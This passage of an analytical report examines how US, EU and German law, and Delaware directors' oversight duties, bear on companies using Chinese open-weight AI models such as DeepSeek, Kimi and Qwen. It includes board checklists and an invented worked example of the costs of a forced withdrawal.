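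Controls on chips affect the next model more than the current one. The rule of 16 November requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries to identify their users, according to KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. The rule also adds case-by-case licences for chip sales to five countries where the risk of diversion is high, including Malaysia and Singapore. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as an interim final rule, meaning it applies at once but officials may still revise it. It took effect twelve days after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it cannot affect that model.

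An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that controls on chip-making machines still impose real delays but no longer determine who leads in AI, because developers around the world improve open models. An earlier Just Security article on blanket bans argues that controls on the models themselves would be porous. Both are probably right about weights that are already public. The first may underrate delay, though, because defenders get an extra year to prepare if a dangerous ability reaches open models a year later.

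Large customers are the last point of control and the one the US government has used most. A purchasing ban does not constrain attackers, but it is quick, legally safe and easy to audit. It also affects private customers, because a software company that sells to both them and the government will often build one product that satisfies both.

### One model and three companies

DeepSeek V4-Pro is a Chinese model whose weights are already on servers around the world. An American defence contractor, an American retailer and a German pump manufacturer that wanted to use it would each be in a different legal position. Those positions would change if they chose Kimi K3 or DeepSeek's own API instead.

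| Company | V4-Pro on its own servers | Kimi K3 on its own servers | DeepSeek's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractor | Forbidden in defence work | Depends on how widely section 1532 applies | Forbidden in defence work |
| Retailer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with limits on customer data |
| German manufacturer | Allowed; duties depend on the use | The same | Allowed only if any transfer of personal data to China is lawful |

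Section 1532 applies according to who developed the model, not where the data goes, so the contractor is still covered if it runs the model on its own servers. Freshfields describes the ban as applying during the performance of defence and intelligence contracts, so the contractor might still be able to use V4-Pro to write advertisements for its civilian products. WilmerHale describes the ban on contractors without that limit, and few companies will want to rely on the narrower reading. A contractor that knowingly bills the government while breaking a contract term that imposes the ban risks triple damages under the False Claims Act. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers case by case, for example for scientific research.

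The retailer is free to use the model, since the DHS order does not stop private businesses from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). If the retailer uses DeepSeek's API, however, a Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts giving Chinese companies access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. For financial data, bulk means records on more than 10,000 people, a threshold that even a modest chain of shops would exceed.

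A Commerce rule on foreign technology or sanctions on DeepSeek could quickly end the retailer's freedom to use the model. For now, price gives the retailer a strong reason to stay with it. DeepSeek charges $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro and Anthropic charges $50 for Fable 5, according to Tom's Hardware. However, a retailer would rarely need Fable 5 for the same work.

None of the American bans applies directly to the German manufacturer, unless it supplies parts to an American defence contractor whose contract extends the ban to suppliers. The AI Act leaves DeepSeek responsible for the model and makes the manufacturer responsible for what it builds with it. The manufacturer has few duties if V4-Pro summarises maintenance reports, but if the model controls a part that keeps a pump from bursting, the Act treats the system as high-risk, and the manufacturer will have to meet much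 stricter requirements as those rules take effect.

German regulators have concentrated on DeepSeek's app. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported it to Apple and Google as unlawful because it sent users' data to China. That complaint does not apply to a copy of the model in the manufacturer's own building. If the European Commission ordered DeepSeek to withdraw V4-Pro from the European market, the order would be addressed to DeepSeek, and the manufacturer's copy would keep running. The manufacturer's lawyers would have to work out whether it could go on selling pumps that contain the model.

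## What company directors owe and have to decide

American law lets most private companies run a Chinese model on their own servers, so their directors have to decide whether to run one. Shareholders can sue directors who neglect a serious risk, but they rarely win. Directors who have studied the risk and recorded their reasons are unlikely to be held liable for a lawful choice that turns out badly.

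### The duty of oversight

Delaware law matters most because about two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there, according to a 2026 article by Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank. Delaware law gives directors two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders.

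Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors met these duties when they made a decision. Slawotsky (2024) explains in *U.S. Corporate Director Responsibilities to Oversee National Security Threats* that shareholders normally have to show gross negligence or irrationality to overcome the presumption. Suppose a board compares Kimi with Claude, chooses Kimi because it costs half as much, and loses money when the US government bans it a year later. A court would probably leave that decision alone.

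Directors can breach their duty of oversight by making no good-faith effort to set up a system that reports the company's central risks to them, or by consciously ignoring the warnings of such a system. Lawyers call a claim for either breach a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about a health-care company. Both breaches require bad faith, and the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) stresses that even gross negligence is not enough. Since 2006 the Delaware courts have treated oversight as part of the duty of loyalty. Directors may therefore have to pay damages for a breach, because a company's charter can protect them from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

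In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court made the duty more demanding for some risks. Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream, had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Its board had no committee for food safety and no regular reports on it. The court called food safety "essential and mission critical" to such a company and let the shareholders' suit go ahead. A board therefore needs its own way to monitor a mission-critical risk and can't wait for managers to bring it up.

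Two Boeing cases show how much difference a monitoring system makes. Before the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang* (Tian and Sonnenfeld, 2026) recounts that a judge let the shareholders' claims proceed in 2021 and that the case settled for $237.5 million. Boeing's board had by then responded to the crashes by creating a safety committee, and managers had begun to report on safety at every board meeting. Even so, in January 2024 a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet over Portland because workers had not put back its bolts after a repair.

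Shareholders sued again and devoted 95 pages of their complaint to routine reports to the board, which they presented as ignored warnings. The judge dismissed the case on 13 August 2026. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that she saw the reports as evidence of directors doing their job. They also point out that directors may use their judgment about business risks but have no discretion to disobey a clear legal obligation. This distinction settles many questions about Chinese models.

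### How often shareholders succeed

The Weinberg Center's *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023) counted 21 rulings after the Blue Bell decision on whether to dismiss an oversight claim. Courts let four of the first nine claims proceed, but only one of the next twelve. Shiman's *Oversizing Caremark* (2025) studied every Delaware oversight case since the doctrine began and concluded that the doctrine has changed how boards behave much more than it has made directors liable.

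The first trial of a Caremark claim, against Blue Bell's directors, ended in March 2026, thirty years after the case that gave the doctrine its name. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would very probably win.

Oversight claims do better when a monitoring system was missing or somebody gave a specific warning. In one claim that survived a bid for dismissal, the drug maker Teligent accused its former directors of an "utter failure" to set up board-level monitoring of regulatory compliance, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. A case against directors of Regions Financial involves a whistleblowing lawyer and a regulator's finding after a multi-year investigation. The court's *Order Denying Application to Certify Interlocutory Appeal* describes that claim as unusual.

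Oversight suits rarely succeed, but they still pose a risk to directors. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) observes that one now follows virtually every corporate fiasco, and that judges have to infer from outside evidence what directors were thinking. Board minutes are often the best such evidence, and shareholders can obtain them before they sue. Minutes that show directors discussing a risk and asking for more work on it are the best defence. If the minutes never mention the risk, the directors may have to explain why.

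German law is formally stricter. A German public company has a management board that runs it and a separate supervisory board, whereas an American company has one board for both jobs. German managers can owe the company damages for ordinary negligence, which means taking less care than a prudent manager would, and they have to prove that they were careful. In 2013 a Munich court ordered a former finance chief of Siemens to pay the company €15 million because the management board had not built an effective system to prevent bribery. Germany also has a business judgment rule, so an informed decision to use Qwen would get similar protection in both countries. But a manager in Munich who never thought to ask which models the company used would face a greater risk of liability than a director in Delaware who made the same mistake.

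### Slawotsky's argument about national security

Slawotsky argued in 2024 that a threat to American national security can be a mission-critical risk for a company, as listeria was for Blue Bell. He was writing about the rivalry with China in general and did not discuss open-weight models. He gave two reasons for his view.

The first is the risk of prosecution. The major oversight cases followed large penalties or violations of federal law, and the government was punishing companies more often for endangering national security. He cites the Justice Department's 2022 case against the cement maker Lafarge, whose executives had paid terrorist groups as a cost of doing business. The department said this "was not their choice to make". If the fines could cripple a company, avoiding such conduct is as critical to it as food safety is to a food company.

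Slawotsky's second reason concerns long-term value and the environmental, social and governance (ESG) movement. A deal that strengthens a Chinese competitor may earn a company a quick profit but damage it ten years later. Helping China could also weaken American ideas of political rights, which he thinks ESG should promote. He wants boards to monitor security risks continuously, hear from outside experts and perhaps set up a special committee.

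He thinks the argument is strongest for companies in fields such as AI, aerospace and quantum computing, but would extend it to finance, social media, energy and potentially most large businesses. He recognizes that almost any transaction could count as reducing American dominance, and that directors who feared liability for all of them would take too few risks. He also quotes the law professor Stephen Bainbridge, who objects that applying the oversight duty to voluntary social goals would give executives the work of government.

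The first reason is good when there is a law to break, but it gives directors little reason to worry about a lawful use of Qwen, except that they need to notice if the law changes. The second reason is weaker, because a director who thinks that a cheap Chinese model will help the company in the long run is making the kind of judgment that courts protect. Slawotsky's examples also mostly involve American companies that sold, financed or shared something valuable, whereas Airbnb paid Alibaba nothing for its models and gave it no technology. Wide use of Qwen may help Alibaba's tools become a standard, but one company's contribution to that is tiny.

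In a 2026 case about the financial company B. Riley, the Delaware court held that directors' duty of oversight covers compliance inside the company and does not require them to detect misconduct by others (Sultanian, 2026, *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*). So if Moonshot broke the law when it distilled Claude, the directors of a company that uses Kimi would not be in breach just because they failed to find out. But they would have to act if sanctions then made their company's use of Kimi unlawful.

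Courts have little experience with either part of the question. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by May 2026. The nearest live case on national security is against Nvidia's directors. Shareholders accuse them of ignoring warning signs about the relationship between chief executive Jensen Huang and an alleged Chinese spy (Law360, *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair*). Tian identifies the alleged spy as the head of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer suspected of passing banned chips to China. Nvidia says a review found no diversion. The suit could test Slawotsky's first reason, because export law clearly covers Nvidia's chips. But even a win for the shareholders would offer little guidance to the directors of a retailer that downloads Qwen.

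### Which companies face a mission-critical risk

*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Safra Center for Ethics, points out that the Delaware courts have no clear test for what is mission-critical. Most of the cases concern a law that the company must obey to stay in its main business. An exception is the case of SolarWinds, a software company whose product was hacked. The court dismissed the claim, but it accepted that cybersecurity was critical for such a company even though no specific law was at issue.

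These cases suggest the following answers for five American companies.

| Company | What could go wrong | Is it mission-critical? |
|---|---|---|
| A retailer that writes product descriptions with Qwen on its own servers | It has to switch models | Almost certainly not |
| A software company whose only product is a fine-tuned Kimi | A ban ends the product | Yes for the business, but a suit would probably fail while the use is lawful |
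| A defence contractor with engineers who like DeepSeek | It breaks a purchasing ban and loses its main customer | Probably, because of the ban |
| An insurer that sends claims files to DeepSeek's API | It breaks data law | Probably, if it handles sensitive data on a large scale |
| A bank that uses Claude to decide who gets a loan | It breaks lending law | Probably, although the model is American |

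The model's origin matters most for the contractor. Even for the contractor, the critical risk is breaking a purchasing rule, and its directors need regular reports on compliance whatever they think about China. Meson says the duty of board-level oversight almost certainly applies when AI handles credit decisions, insurance underwriting, hiring or large amounts of sensitive data. The duty depends on how the company uses the model, so it would still apply to the bank if it chose an American one.

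The software company is the hardest case. Losing Kimi could destroy it, and a sensible board would discuss that risk at every meeting. But a court looking for a broken law would not find one. If the directors had discussed the risk and decided to accept it, the business judgment rule would very likely protect them. They might be liable only if they had never discussed it, and even then shareholders would have to show bad faith.

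### What boards do now

Meson cites IBM research in which 63% of organisations had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. That figure doesn't measure board oversight, because a company can have a good policy that its directors have never read. Lawyers at Alston & Bird say that most companies lack suitable governance structures and directors who understand AI well enough (Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap*). Law firms sell help with this problem, but their claim fits the evidence from developers, where few boards have left any public trace of a release decision.

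In *Boards Confront the US-China AI Race*, published by the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), Kirsch tells directors to make sure management has strict data security, a plan for complying with different countries' rules, and backup vendors. He thinks boards contribute most by working on flexible plans, because AI changes so fast.

The law firm Baker McKenzie gave more detailed advice in 2026. The firm said a company should list the models it uses and record each one's vendor, hosting location, data flows and the business functions that would suffer without it. The company should then estimate how likely it is to lose each model and how bad the loss would be. It can then prepare alternatives, such as using several models or running separate systems for the United States and China, and rehearse its response to a sudden political change in a tabletop exercise.

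Neither piece of advice tells boards to avoid Chinese models, and Baker McKenzie suggests keeping an open-weight model as a backup. A company that depends on a closed service could therefore use Kimi as its backup, while at another company Kimi could be the main risk.

Public companies also have to tell investors about material risks. Slawotsky argues that directors could be liable if the company hides a transaction's national-security risk and a prosecution follows. An adopter should consider disclosing where the model in an important product came from and what would happen if the company could no longer use it, because a general sentence about relying on other companies' AI would include neither fact.

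DoorDash told Congress that it could drop most of its Chinese models almost immediately, so each of those models is probably immaterial to its investors. A company whose main product is built on Kimi would find it hard to argue that the model is immaterial. The Securities and Exchange Commission was scrutinising companies' AI disclosures, according to a law-firm headline carried by CLS Blue Sky Blog in November 2026.

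### What an adopter's board should ask

**Which models does the company use, including those inside products it buys?** In August 2026 Thomson Reuters announced Thomson-1, a document-review model built on an adapted version of Alibaba's Qwen. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, built its Tenet model on Kimi K3. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) describes both. A bank's lawyers may therefore be using a Chinese model even though nobody at the bank chose one. Unlike Thomson Reuters and Harvey, Anysphere did not at first name its base model, so a contract should require suppliers to name the base model and give notice before changing it.

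**How a company accesses each model** determines who receives its data and who can cut it off, and affects who pays when something goes wrong. Ropes & Gray's *DeepSeek Legal Considerations for Enterprise Users* (2025) found that DeepSeek's terms gave users no protection against legal claims and required them to protect DeepSeek. American suppliers' terms can also offer customers little protection. Meson cites a market analysis in which 88% of AI vendors limited their liability to the monthly subscription fee. A company that downloads free weights usually has nobody to claim from. It also makes more of the design decisions, and Meson argues that a company's accountability grows with its control.

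**Which government contracts forbid any of these models?** The board needs a list of the company's federal contracts and subcontracts, checked against the answers to the first two questions. It needs this before it discusses cost, because directors are not allowed to weigh the savings from a model against the chance of being caught using it unlawfully. If nobody can say whether a ban covers a supplier's product, the company should keep that product away from the contract until it has a written answer.

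Baker McKenzie suggests asking "which business processes would fail if model ABC became unavailable?" The answer depends on how access ends. An API can stop the same afternoon, as Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026, while a self-hosted copy keeps working but becomes outdated.

A backup vendor helps only if the same event can't stop both models. An American ban on Chinese models could stop both Qwen and Kimi, and an American order against closed models could stop both Claude and GPT. The CSA, quoted in ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, warns that organisations without "a tested open-weight fallback" are at a disadvantage when a closed model refuses to help during an attack. Testing matters because a model that nobody has connected to the company's systems may take months to put in place.

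**Who may approve an exception?** Engineers will want to try models that the policy doesn't cover. If every request has to go to the directors, engineers will either stop experimenting or, more likely, experiment without asking. A workable rule might let the head of engineering approve trials on invented data, require the general counsel's approval for trials on customer data, and allow no exceptions for work under a contract that bans the model. Each approval should have an end date. The board could receive a count of exceptions twice a year and see individual ones only when they affect something critical.

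Naming an approver also has legal consequences. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers have their own duty of oversight within their areas. So a general counsel who approves a supplier's contract and then ignores warnings about the supplier's AI model cannot leave the problem to the board.

### What a forced withdrawal does to the savings

Suppose a company can buy a closed service for $10 million a year or run a Chinese model on its own servers for $5 million. All the figures in this example are invented. If the government or an important customer forced the company to withdraw the Chinese model, replacing it would cost $10 million.

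The Chinese model saves the company $5 million a year, but there is a chance *p* of a forced withdrawal within the year, which would cost $10 million. The model is cheaper on average if *p* × $10 million is less than $5 million, or *p* is below 50%. Few people would put the chance that high, so the decision looks easy.

Now suppose the company also earns $40 million of profit from government contracts, and would lose it in the same event. The possible loss rises to $50 million while the saving stays the same, so the break-even chance falls to 10%. A director now has to be fairly confident that Washington won't act.

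The company could also spend $1 million a year to keep a fallback ready. Engineers would connect a second model, test it every month and write down how to switch, so that a withdrawal would cost $2 million instead of $10 million.

| Situation | Yearly saving over the closed service | Loss if forced to withdraw | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government contracts, no fallback | $5 million | $10 million | 50% |
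| No government contracts, with a fallback | $4 million | $2 million | None: cheaper even if withdrawal is certain |
| Government profit at stake, no fallback | $5 million | $50 million | 10% |
| Government profit at stake, with a fallback that cannot save it | $4 million | $42 million | 9.5% |
| Government profit at stake, with a fallback that saves it | $4 million | $2 million | None: cheaper even if withdrawal is certain |

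For a company without government contracts, the Chinese model with a fallback costs less than the closed service even in a year when the company has to withdraw the model. It would pay $5 million for the model, $1 million for the fallback and $2 million to switch, a total of $8 million. The company can therefore choose this option over the closed service without guessing the chance of withdrawal. The fallback itself costs $1 million and reduces the loss from a withdrawal by $8 million, so it pays for itself on average only if the chance of withdrawal is above 12.5%. Below that, a company that cares only about average cost would do without it, but a cautious board might still buy it to limit the loss in a bad year.

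With government contracts, the same fallback makes the break-even chance slightly worse, because it addresses the $10 million switching cost but not the $40 million. The result would be very different if the fallback also saved the contracts, for example because the customer would accept a quick change of model. The board should therefore check what the contracts say would make the customer leave before it spends the $1 million.

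It may be better to separate the government work from the start. If that work is a fifth of the total, the company could run it on the closed service for $2 million and the rest on the Chinese model for $4 million, saving $4 million compared with using the closed service for everything. If replacing the Chinese model in the civilian business would cost $8 million, the break-even chance of having to replace it is back to 50%. The company can split the work this way only if its contracts allow a Chinese model elsewhere in the company, and lawyers disagree about how far the defence ban reaches.

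The 10% figure applies to a possible future ban. If a contract or statute already forbids the model, the company must not use it, and the calculation is irrelevant. A board paper that weighed the savings against the chance of being caught would be close to written proof of bad faith.

The example also assumes that nobody can withdraw the closed service. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models immediately, and the Pentagon announced that it would label the company a supply-chain risk, according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026). If losing the closed service would cost as much as losing the Chinese model, the comparison depends on how much more likely one loss is than the other. With the government profit at stake and a 5% chance of losing the closed service, the Chinese model would break even at a 15% chance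 of loss.

The financial case for the cheaper model also gets stronger the longer a company uses it before a ban. A company with no government contracts that saves $5 million a year would cover the $10 million cost of a withdrawal in two years, so it would still be ahead if a ban came in the third.

### What a developer's board should ask before release

For a company that makes only AI models, a dangerous model is the closest equivalent to contaminated ice cream. California and the European Union also legally require some safety testing, so a careless release could break the law as well as being a bad decision. The directors of such a company need their own regular reports on model safety, which should arrive early enough for them to stop a release.

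Before they agree to publish weights, they could ask management these questions:

1. What can the model do after a well-funded group removes its safeguards and trains it further? Who outside the company has checked?
2. How much does it add to what people can already download?
3. Did the company have the right to use the training data and any outputs it distilled? It can't take the weights back if a court later says no.
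4. Which governments require a test, a notice, a registration or a licence first?
5. How much API revenue will the company lose, and what will it sell to people who have the model for free?
6. Who recommended against release, and what was their reason?
7. Who will watch for misuse afterwards and publish corrected versions?

The third question has already reached the courts. In November 2026 shareholders accused Alphabet's directors of ignoring red flags about training AI on creative works and voiceprints without permission, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. The shareholders have not proved their claims.

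The sixth question is there because summaries for directors tend to leave out disagreement. If a board reads the best argument against release and still approves the release, it has made a business judgment, and a court is unlikely to interfere if someone later misuses the model. The board has less evidence that it exercised judgment if it heard only from the team responsible for the launch.

### What directors cannot know

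Most directors attend a handful of meetings a year and learn about the company from its managers, which the law accepts. Michael Peregrine and Aaron Sorensen, in an October 2026 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, describe directors' long-standing right to rely on management's reports and ask whether it still holds when managers use AI to prepare them. This right is little help if the managers are wrong. For example, a company that bought Composer 2 within hours of its release could have told its board in good faith, but wrongly, that it used no Chinese models.

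Meson argues that directors do not have to understand how a language model works, because the legal test is whether they made a good-faith effort to supervise the company's reliance on it. That standard is reasonable, but it protects a board that documents its supervision well even if the model is bad. If a company uses a model for mission-critical work, its directors should probably have someone outside management check the inventory once a year by inspecting the software rather than asking the same managers again.

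Any estimate of the chance of political action is a guess. In July 2026 officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, and by August they had exempted open models from a safety review. A board that updated its estimate after each news story would have changed direction several times that summer. It is more useful to ask whether the chance could plausibly exceed the break-even figure. If that figure is 50%, a director can say with some confidence that the chance is lower. If it is 10%, honest people with the same information will disagree about whether the chance exceeds it, and the company should pay more attention to reducing the loss than to refining the estimate.

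Even the event directors are trying to predict is hard to define, because the government could discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. An OpenAI executive remarked in July that the government need only "direct every agency to issue soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), as quoted in The Stack's *Open models, closed thinking*. A company could then lose customers over a Chinese model that was still legal, and directors will miss this risk if they estimate only the chance of a formal ban.

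A company that operates in several countries may find that no single model suits all of them. Baker McKenzie expects Chinese and American rules to keep tightening, and doubts that the two governments will agree on where the limits should be. A closed American service would usually satisfy the Pentagon, but might not qualify for the most sensitive public contracts under Europe's proposed cloud rules. Both American and European models would be difficult to offer to the public in China, where developers must first satisfy the content regulator. The company may end up using Claude in Virginia, Mistral in Lyon and Qwen in Shanghai, each with its own tests and fallback. The extra cost could cancel out most of the savings that made the Chinese model attractive.
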